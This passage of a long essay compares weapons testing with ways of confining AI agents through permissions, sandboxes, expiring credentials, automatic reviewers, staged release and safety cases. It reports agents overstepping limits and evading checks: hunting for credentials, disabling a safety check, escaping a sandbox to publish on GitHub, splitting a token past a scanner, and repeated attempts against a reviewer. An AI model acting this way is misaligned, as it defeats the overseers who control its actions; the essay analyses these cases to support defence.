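so a clean record is quite likely in spite of the flaw. Now the army moves the gun to a town, where helicopters carry patients to a hospital and make up one in five of the objects that meet the criteria. A fifth of its shots will be wrong. Neither the gun nor its software has changed.

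Extending the record at sea is a poor way to find the flaw. If a fraction *s* of the objects are of the rare kind, then *n* clean engagements include only about *n* × *s* of them, and the highest error rate on that kind still compatible with the record is about

3 / (*n* × *s*)

With 1,000 engagements and *s* = 0.001, this gives 3, or 300%, which is no limit. Bringing it down to 1% would take 300,000 clean engagements at sea. Testers who fly helicopters past the unloaded gun need only 300 clean passes for the same assurance, and the first pass would reveal this flaw.

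A short test of the conditions that are new to a location can therefore be more useful than decades of service elsewhere. The C-RAM program did something like this when it fired the gun at a new kind of target on a desert range. The method's weakness is that testers have to think of the new conditions beforehand, such as the presence of a helicopter.

### How test pilots widen an envelope

Aircraft engineers face a similar problem and have a disciplined way of handling it. The flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and loads at which an aircraft can safely fly. A new aircraft first flies in a small part of it, and the test team then extends the boundary in a process called envelope expansion:

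1. Engineers predict from calculations and wind-tunnel tests how the aircraft will behave at the next point.
2. The pilot first repeats a point that is already safe, then changes one thing by a small step, such as speed.
3. Sensors send measurements to engineers on the ground, who can tell the pilot to stop.
4. The team compares the measurements with the prediction. If they disagree, the pilot goes back to the last safe point, and nobody goes further until the engineers can explain the difference.

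Flutter shows why the steps are small. It is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing within seconds. At each speed, the team shakes the wing and measures the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. Flutter begins when damping reaches zero. In a hypothetical test, damping is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 350 and 4% at 400. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 600 knots, so 500 looks safe.

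The team goes only to 450 knots, where it expects 3% damping but measures 1.5%. Damping has begun to fall faster, and at the new rate it would reach zero at about 480 knots, so a jump straight to 500 might have destroyed the aircraft. The measurements up to 400 knots were accurate, but they did not show how damping would change at higher speeds.

The method fails when people skip a step. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during takeoff tests in Roswell, New Mexico, killing all four people on board. Investigators found that a wing had dropped unexpectedly on two earlier test flights and that the company, under schedule pressure, had continued testing without properly determining why.

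Engineers can apply the same discipline to AI. Wood and colleagues describe a test by the German company Helsing, whose software flew a Gripen E fighter in simulated combat against another Gripen flown by a human pilot. A person aboard the software-flown jet supervised the software throughout.

### What war takes away

A test team decides when to take the next step in widening a weapon's limits, but in war an enemy's new jammer can make last month's limit useless overnight. There may then be no time to make a prediction or take an intermediate step.

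War also removes most of the instruments that would record how the weapon behaved. A one-way drone destroys its own recorder, and the pilot loses video just as the software takes over, so the least tested part of the flight is also the least observed. A second drone often films the strike. Its footage shows what the first drone hit, but seldom who was in a vehicle that was hit or which other objects the software evaluated as possible targets.

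Returning to tighter limits is also harder for a drone unit than for a pilot. A pilot who slows from 450 to 400 knots loses only time. A drone unit that returns to manual steering under heavy jamming goes back to losing most of its drones, and doing so cannot undo a strike on the wrong truck.

The C-RAM program kept more of these conditions than a drone unit can. Its guns and radars stayed on fixed bases and recorded each attack, and its staff could study an engagement within days. A commander who lost confidence could switch off the gun and leave the alarm on.

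### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply robotic weapons for the whole US military. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Project Agincourt is the effort to set up the command by October 2027.

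Owen West, who took leave from his post as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, run the project. In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They promised not to declare weapons ready "on paper". They also want commanders in the Pacific and in Europe to choose different mixes of weapons, because conditions in the two theaters differ. By the same reasoning, a weapon's safety record in one theater would need checking in the other, though MeriTalk mentions no such requirement. The letter gives no start date for operational testing.

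Hegseth's memo calls for a new way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review. It lists one joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Under C-RAM, the Army's separate test command evaluated what the program office wanted to field. A rival Senate proposal would also give a new robotics command authority over its own operational tests. Outside checks were already weaker because Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office by about half in May 2025. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon is revising, still apply.

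The day after Hegseth's announcement, the Army's acting secretary ordered faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of autonomous systems for firing, reconnaissance, breaching obstacles and other tasks. If Congress does not grant the powers Hegseth wants, he can still delegate authorities he already has, according to a November memo reported by Vincent.

Choosing weapons by their test results is better than choosing them by their marketing, but competitions can predictably overstate the winner's accuracy. If 20 drones that each hit 60% of the time take ten shots apiece, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them scores nine or ten. The Pentagon could then buy a drone that scored at least 90% but hits only 60% of the time. A second round of shots would correct this cheaply.

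Competitions also tend to measure hits. If the range contains only targets, a drone that attacks every vehicle it sees will do as well as one that can tell a tank from a bus, and possibly better, because it spends no time telling them apart. Organizers could fix this by adding buses, ambulances and friendly vehicles to the range and disqualifying drones that lock on to them. West and Strasiser's letter, as MeriTalk reports it, does not say whether they will.

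### Learning from use

The best argument for fielding a weapon early is that some facts, such as an enemy's new countermeasures, appear only in combat. A military that waits for complete assurance may also lose people whom an imperfect weapon would have saved. The Pentagon's test office found that C-RAM's warnings and intercepts had been "very effective in reducing casualties" even though the weapon's tactics were still improvised.

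CSIS makes a related argument about competition, writing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from each engagement. But it recommends experimenting in American training and exercises, "in environments the United States controls", before a war forces a decision. It also recommends systematic analysis after each mission as the military expands autonomy. This approach is closer to envelope expansion than to trial and error in battle, and it depends on the military continuing the analysis under the time pressure of war.

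The first objection to learning in combat is that it endangers civilians who, unlike test pilots, have not knowingly accepted the risk. The law of war does not let an attacker treat them as a source of data. The ICRC holds that users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects before activating it, which rules out finding those effects by experiment on a populated road.

Another objection is that the lessons may be wrong. Combat records show hits far more reliably than mistakes, so a unit can become more confident while its error rate rises. Wood and colleagues also expect pressure to reduce human input, as people come to seem like a bottleneck in fast combat, and they doubt the data behind some weapons. A South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, learned from more than 800,000 images, which they calculate would last less than ten hours as film. Hours of film are a crude measure, since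 a varied set of images is more useful for training than a long recording of one tank, but no better measure is public.

These objections have less force where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. If a drone dives on a wreck in an area that civilians have left, the loss is small and a second drone can film it. Trying the same weapon over a road used by buses risks far more harm and reveals less. If a military is going to learn in combat, it has reason to widen the area of operation last.

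A military could also test the software without giving it control. Wherever the radio link still works, the drone's software could record the target it would have chosen while the pilot makes the decision, and analysts could compare the two afterward. Thousands of flights a month would produce an error rate from real battlefields at no added risk to bystanders. But that rate would apply only to places where the link held, and the pressure to let drones choose their own targets comes from places where it fails.

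## Limiting an AI agent's permissions

Companies that build AI agents also deploy systems they cannot test in every situation. An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out tasks with tools, for example by running code or sending requests over a network. A mistake that would only give a chatbot's user a wrong answer may lead an agent to delete a database.

AI agents are even harder to verify than most weapons. A Phalanx only has to decide whether to fire at an object, while users give one agent thousands of kinds of task in whatever words they like, and anything the agent reads can change its next step. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) states that "we cannot assume that code-generating systems are trustworthy or correct".

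Developers limit what an agent can do by setting permissions, which are rules on what it may read, change, run or contact. Software outside the model enforces these rules. Telling an agent to leave the customer records alone is not a permission, because it works only if the model obeys.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company, which makes the Claude models, reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain access to more systems. It has put most of its effort into limiting what an agent can reach rather than watching what it does.

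### Commands as target signatures

Developers can list the commands that an agent may run without asking. The list matches commands by their form, as an anti-radar munition's signature library matches radar signals. OpenAI (2026) describes such a list for Codex, its coding agent, on its employees' computers. Commands that only display proposed code changes run without approval, while specific dangerous commands need approval or are blocked.

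A narrow allowlist entry is fairly safe because few harmful commands match it. But an entry that allows every command beginning with "python" allows almost anything, because the agent can write and run any Python program. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that broad rules like this "often erase the very boundary" that a reviewer is meant to guard.

Users still write broad permission rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets shell commands run without asking for approval. Of these users, 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with every restriction switched off, as they report in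 *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

Even a precise match does not reveal a command's purpose. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds scratch files or the only copy of someone's research, just as a radar pulse does not show whose radar sent it.

### Confined files and networks as a search area

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer in which the agent can work freely, similar to a munition's search box. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which Claude Code can change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any program the agent starts.

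Anthropic argues that an agent's network access and file access must both be limited. An agent with an open network could send out private files, and an agent with access to every file could change the settings that keep it off the network.

Spoofing can lead a munition out of its geographic box, but an operating system enforces an agent's file limits even when the agent is wrong about where it is working. Network limits are weaker because an approved website may also accept uploads or run programs for its visitors, which lets the agent do those things too. Anthropic now suggests treating approval of a site as permission for everything the agent could do there.

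### Expiring credentials and run budgets as a timer

A credential is a secret, such as a password or access token, that proves to another system who is asking. If a token expires after an hour, the other system rejects it from then on, even if the agent malfunctions. In this respect, an expiring token is more like a mine's battery, which disables the mine by running out, than its self-destruct timer, which has to work.

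An agent that never holds the secret is safer still. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex uses secrets during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. Anthropic gives its web agent a limited credential that works only with a separate program, which checks each request and adds the real credential.

Developers can also give a run a budget of steps, time or money. A ten-minute budget limits an agent that acts every five seconds to 120 actions. But a budget doesn't limit the harm each action can do, and one command can erase a whole disk. Anything the agent has set up also stays in place when the budget runs out, so a scheduled job keeps running, much as a mine can stay armed after a battle ends.

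### Written policies as doctrine statements

Users of coding agents write if-then rules similar to an Aegis crew's doctrine statements. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, an "allow" rule lets a tool run without approval, an "ask" rule makes the agent wait for a person, and a "deny" rule blocks the tool.

Aegis crews have to test how overlapping doctrine statements interact. Anthropic removed part of that problem in Claude Code by always checking deny rules first. If one rule allows every command of the version-control program Git and another denies publishing to the main copy of the code, Claude Code blocks the publication whichever rule the user wrote first. Anthropic says deny rules hold in every mode, including the one that skips approvals. OpenAI lets administrators set requirements that users cannot override, much as only a ship's captain or a delegate may activate weapons doctrine.

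Turning a person's wishes into a rule is harder, as with "hostile intent". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule against all deletions would have prevented this, but it would also block deletions that users want.

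Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use a second AI model to judge whether the user really authorized an action. This model can apply some of the judgment that a fixed rule lacks, but it makes mistakes. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, Anthropic's reviewing model missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

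### Test systems as closed airspace

A developer can remove everything an agent could harm instead of improving its judgment. An agent that works on a copy of a shop's database with invented customers cannot lose a real order. Closing airspace works in the same way, and both measures fail if something that could be harmed remains inside. Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes includes attempts to restructure a live database.

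In 2026, agents from several laboratories reached real systems outside their limits, some of them during misconfigured tests.

A test system mistakenly connected to live ones can be more dangerous than an ordinary deployment, because people who believe the agent can't reach anything real have little reason to restrict it or watch it closely. Similarly, an air-defense crew will fire more readily if it believes no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. Before the agent starts, someone therefore has to check the separation by trying to reach a live system from inside the test.

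### An agent that fixes one bug

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a cent too much, and a developer asks an agent to fix the error. The shop's code is in a repository, which stores the files and their history. The agent needs to read the code, correct the calculation, run the shop's tests and hand over the result.

The limits in this example resemble those on Copilot, the coding agent of the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, Copilot can reach only the repository it is working on and publish only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/". A firewall limits its internet access by default, and GitHub destroys Copilot's working environment after each session. The one-hour token in the example is invented.

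| Permission | Worst harm it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Read every file in this repository | The agent finds a password that someone left in the code |
| Edit files in a temporary copy | It ruins the copy, or changes a failing test so that it passes |
| Run the shop's tests | It rewrites a test first, and so runs any program it likes inside the sandbox |
| Download code libraries from one approved site | It installs a malicious library, or sends out what it has read if the site accepts uploads |
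| Publish to its own branch with a one-hour token | It publishes the password where every colleague can see it |
| Submit the change to a person | The person accepts a harmful change, which then reaches customers |

Most of these harms are small compared with what the agent could do with the developer's own account. If that account can access 200 repositories and the live database, the limits leave the agent with access to one repository and no live data.

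Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a password and contact an outside site can leak the password. Six permissions make 15 pairs, so someone who approves them one at a time can easily overlook a dangerous pair. Removing the password from the code would prevent this leak, as would downloading the libraries during setup and then switching the network off.

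Limiting permissions cannot remove the last harm in the table, because the agent's task is to change the shop's code. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, Copilot does not create or merge a pull request, a formal proposal to change the code, on its own, so a person makes the decision. GitHub also has Copilot check its code for security problems before it finishes. Someone with the right to change the repository must approve any automated job that the agent's pull request would start. Such a job may have access to secrets that the agent does not.

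### Fifty requests a day

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 5% of them, an invented but plausible share, need a person's approval. That person gets 50 requests a day, or about one every ten minutes of an eight-hour day. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 720 actions in 10,000 that went beyond the sandbox, which would mean 72 requests a day for this agent. Someone running five agents would get several hundred.

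Nearly all of the agent's requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the person reviewing them sees a dangerous one about once every 20 working days and approves about a thousand harmless ones in between. Similar conditions encouraged automation bias among Patriot missile crews.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. This does not prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and a careful person might approve as many. The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts, so they do object when they can easily picture what they are deciding about.

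Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests (50 is one day's worth in the example above).

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. At 50 requests a day and 250 working days, a person would face about 12 or 13 dangerous requests a year. At the testers' rate, the person would approve about 11 of them, while the automatic reviewer would let one or two through. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces human approval. Still, a person would have to be far more careful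 than these testers to match the reviewer. The blogger Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval requests, but he stresses the 11% of commands that the reviewer failed to block.

Having both a tester and the automatic reviewer check each command would have helped very little. Only six testers refused a command that the reviewer allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

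Confining an agent reduces the number of permission requests it makes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its sandbox cut them by 84% in internal use, which would turn 50 a day into 8. A person could consider eight requests carefully, but the experiment gives little reason to expect this, because even testers who had seen few requests approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. The sandbox helps mainly by stopping many harmful actions without anyone having to notice them.

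### How users give up approving

People trust AI agents more as they use them, as they did with the weapons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. In weapons terms, users move from Semi-Auto to Auto-Special. Watching can catch mistakes that unfold slowly, such as an agent rewriting the wrong file, but not a deletion that takes half a second.

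Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group more trusting even if nobody changed their mind. Other figures do suggest that people loosen their own limits, though. Anthropic found that by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approvals, and the share of users with a self-written allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

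In August 2026, the company made automatic review the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The Pentagon's rule on AI-written code

The US military limits what can be done with code after an AI agent writes it. *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), a software instruction from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), states that "AI-generated code will be considered unverified input". The Pentagon's chief information officer signed it on 31 August and it took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

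The instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. All other AI-written code must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code. Developers remain accountable for AI-written code, and teams must record which models and versions they used so they can trace the affected code if a model turns out to have a flaw.

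This approach does not depend on how reliable the AI is, because it inspects the code the AI produces. The inspection is its weak point because someone has to decide which functions are critical, and a flawed function left off that list gets only the ordinary checks. Trębacz and colleagues also warned in 2025 that agents produce code faster than people can thoroughly review it.

At least one military site seems to review strictly. An official at the Navy's Dahlgren weapons laboratory in Virginia said that its teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it goes into use, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. This is one official's estimate, and it may partly reflect poor code, but it is much higher than the 3% of permission requests that Claude Code users refuse. Dahlgren's developers can read and test a finished piece of work, while someone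 who gets a permission request in the middle of a task sees one command and wants the agent to continue.

### When the agent can change the limit

An AI agent may be able to change its own limits, whereas a Harpy cannot redraw its search box and a mine cannot reset its timer. The agent's limits are made of the same things it works with, such as files, commands and messages. If the agent can edit the file that lists its allowed commands, it can add to the list. If a person or another model has to approve an action, the agent can write a persuasive reason for it.

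An agent can try to bypass its permissions without malice. Trębacz and colleagues explain that developers optimize the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary "as just another obstacle to overcome". Anthropic's examples fit this description. One agent began searching the computer for other credentials after its login failed, and another retried an update that had failed a safety check with the check switched off.

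An agent must not be able to override its own limits, and the simplest way to ensure this is to put them out of its reach. Codex can read its own settings folder but not change it, and Claude Code protects certain files in nearly every mode. A credential kept outside the sandbox is safe from anything the agent does inside it, just as a Phalanx cannot fire rounds that nobody has loaded.

An AI reviewer needs a different protection because it has to consider what the agent proposes. Anthropic shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands, and withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve a command. OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent whose only job is to approve or refuse.

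Repeated attempts are a further problem. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with artificial cases, and after improvements the reviewer missed 7% of them, down from 12%. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.93^*n*

If each attack has a 7% chance of getting past the reviewer and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 20% for three attempts and about 77% for twenty. Claude Code therefore stops relying on the reviewer after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, and goes back to asking the user. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were harsher than real traffic, so 7% is not the everyday rate. Real attempts are also not independent, because the agent receives the reason for each refusal. This usually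 helps it find a safer way to do the task but could also help it get past the reviewer.

When the operating system blocks an action, repeating the attempt gives the same result unless the software has a flaw. This makes a fixed limit much easier to verify than the agent, since engineers have to test one small program rather than every task a user might think of. It is also why OpenAI advises users who get too many requests to fix the sandbox's boundary before adjusting the reviewer.

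A fixed limit cannot prevent harm done inside it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox, where their reviewer does not check its actions, or submit a request that looks harmless. They recommend also monitoring such a model in other ways, including by reading its written reasoning.

Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A sandbox that contained an older model for a year may therefore not contain a more capable one, so developers have to test it again before they put the new model inside.

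## Limiting where and to whom AI agents are released

After putting an agent in a sandbox, a developer still has to decide who may use it. The same model with the same permissions is less risky when a hospital's security team uses it than when an anonymous account does. Developers therefore also limit who can use an agent, in what settings and for what purposes, and decide how it is monitored. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks, and notes that deployment has many types and degrees.

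### Who gets Astra's cyber functions

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes the risk that people misuse the model from the risk that the model takes unauthorized actions while working for an honest user.

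Limits on users address misuse. When the company released Astra in September 2026, it reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. Its access program, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary use. In late November, the program's help page from OpenAI gave these terms for Astra:

| Access | Who can get it | Astra's safeguards | Intended uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Customers whose plan includes Astra | Standard | Reviewing and patching code |
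| Daybreak Blue | Verified security workers and organizations | Standard | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks |
| Daybreak Red | Separately approved organizations | Fewer refusals | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits |

Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and not in products for their own customers. The option for fewer refusals is also off by default, so approved users have to turn it on in the Codex app. Aegis crews similarly keep their doctrine statements ready but inactive.

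Vetting reduces misuse partly by reducing the number of users. Suppose 10 million people can use a model and one in 100,000 is a capable attacker, for a total of 100 attackers. If the developer admits only 5,000 people, chosen at random, the expected number of attackers falls to 0.05. The actual number could be higher, because attackers have more reason than most people to apply. Legitimate use also falls by the same factor, so vetting is worthwhile only if it picks the people who would do the most good with the model.

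Some security researchers think OpenAI's limits are too strict. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports their complaint that the limits on Blue leave defenders behind attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI said in September that Blue customers would get Astra's advanced cyber functions after the testers, but Blue customers still did not have them by late November.

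OpenAI drew the opposite complaint after it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that the company was now openly selling capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted teams two weeks earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in an internal test on recent browser flaws, the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But ordinary customers do not get all of that capability, because OpenAI tightened the default refusals. By the company's own account, this made GPT-6.2 less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

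The weakness described in the complaint remains, because everyone can buy the model that has the capability, and only refusals and misuse detectors limit its use. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick GPT-6 Astra into cyber misuse, the model refused 91.5% of requests, so about one in twelve got past its refusals.

### Trying a model on the company's own staff

Developers can also release an agent to their own employees first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. The company gave a limited group of staff monitored access to it and soon saw failures that its tests had missed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but it spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub. In another, it split an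 access token into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognize it.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. When researchers replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it had not timed out.

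The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention. The replay is good evidence about failures like those that prompted the safeguards, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

A pause also cannot undo the release of what a model has already made public. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen the method, and several later records cite it. This method only made training a small model faster, but closing the submission would have been just as late if the model had published a password.

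Internal use can be more dangerous than a public release if the company applies weaker safeguards to it. The July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI evaluation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, which it did not learn of until a week later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation and monitoring since then, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

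### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

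The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within limits. Pushing through is useful when an agent is missing a file but dangerous when it is missing a permission.

Vetting users would not have solved this problem, because the model would overreach for an honest bank engineer as it would for anyone else, and it would do so in an account connected to the bank's systems. This helps explain why OpenAI could release a model with critical cyber capabilities under restrictions, yet held back a successor whose main fault was exceeding its instructions.

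OpenAI worked on both risks for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model released to selected Daybreak Red customers in November. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

### What a safety case argues

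*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers adopted them.

A case for the agent that fixes one bug in an online shop might claim that the agent will not cause the shop a serious loss. It could rest on these steps:

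| Step | Evidence | Change that removes the support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach customer data | Engineers tried to connect from inside the sandbox and failed | Someone connects the live database |
| Harmful changes do not reach customers | A developer reviews each change and caught most of the faults that testers planted | The agent starts submitting 50 changes a day |
| The agent seldom writes harmful code | It fixed the shop's past bugs correctly | The shop switches to a newer model |

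In the first two rows, the argument fails even though the agent stays the same. The argument supports the agent only within an operating envelope, so anyone who moves it outside that envelope needs a new argument.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases come before frontier training runs. There is no finished model to test at that point, so the case can cite how earlier models behaved but must rely heavily on the isolation of the training environment, the monitoring, and how quickly staff can stop the run.

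In a September training run at OpenAI, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts every five seconds would take about 1,800 actions between the alert and the stop. A safety case for such a run would have to show that 1,800 actions could do little harm or that staff would react faster. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since resumed training with the models' internet access cut off. Cutting off access is a sounder basis for a safety case than relying on staff to notice an alert.

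The main danger is that developers write the safety case to justify a launch they already want. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft before one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case rested on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the safety case would make that mistake less likely.

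### Who may set the limits

A manufacturer usually delivers a weapon with a manual, and the military then decides where to use it. An AI company can keep more control by writing limits into its contract or running the model on its own computers. In early 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic had a dispute over whether an AI company should keep such control.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

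Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a private company deciding what the military may do. A company cannot foresee every mission, and a commander who relies on a tool needs to know that its maker will not withdraw it in a crisis. Unlike a company's executives, governments also answer to voters and courts for how they use force.

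Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and engage targets without people. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve them and did not oppose partially autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone.

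The two exceptions rest on different arguments. The weapons exception is about verification. A maker that has tested its model knows better than a customer how far the evidence shows it to be reliable, and better evidence could justify relaxing the limit. The surveillance exception would remain even if the model never made a mistake, because the objection is to what the government would do with accurate results. Anthropic's test data give it no special authority on that point, though a company may still refuse to sell for a purpose it considers wrong.

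The Pentagon's position would also be stronger if its own limits, such as those in Directive 3000.09, were harder to waive or rewrite.

NSPM-11, the June memorandum that ordered an update of that directive, also covers companies that sell AI to national security agencies. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command, which supports the Pentagon's answer because a vendor that can veto a use is outside that chain. But even if a commander alone decides where to use a model, someone still has to tell that commander which conditions its tests covered.

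Under Daybreak, OpenAI sets the outer limits, and a customer's administrators choose which employees get access within them. Aegis works somewhat similarly, since the Navy sets the rules and each captain chooses the settings. This arrangement works only if both sides accept who sets the outer limits, and Anthropic and the Pentagon did not.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to confine

A safety case for a model that has to handle "everything people ask" can rely on almost no context. OpenAI therefore makes trusted access "specific to the approved domain and use", according to its GPT-6.2 documentation, quoted in thezvi's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

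Limiting access to a model only slows the spread of its capabilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that someone can train a second model on the first one's outputs, and that even harmless coding answers may teach it skills useful for attacks. The second model does not inherit the first one's safeguards. Hidden reasoning is especially valuable for such training, and OpenAI reports that new defenses cut the success rate of attempts to extract it from 54.0% to 0.2% in an internal test, but ordinary answers are still available to every customer.

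Updates also make evidence about a model obsolete quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra was released only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Daybreak accounts for this by giving some newer models less freedom at first, instead of automatically extending the trust given to earlier versions. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, a lighter model, but not from GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol.

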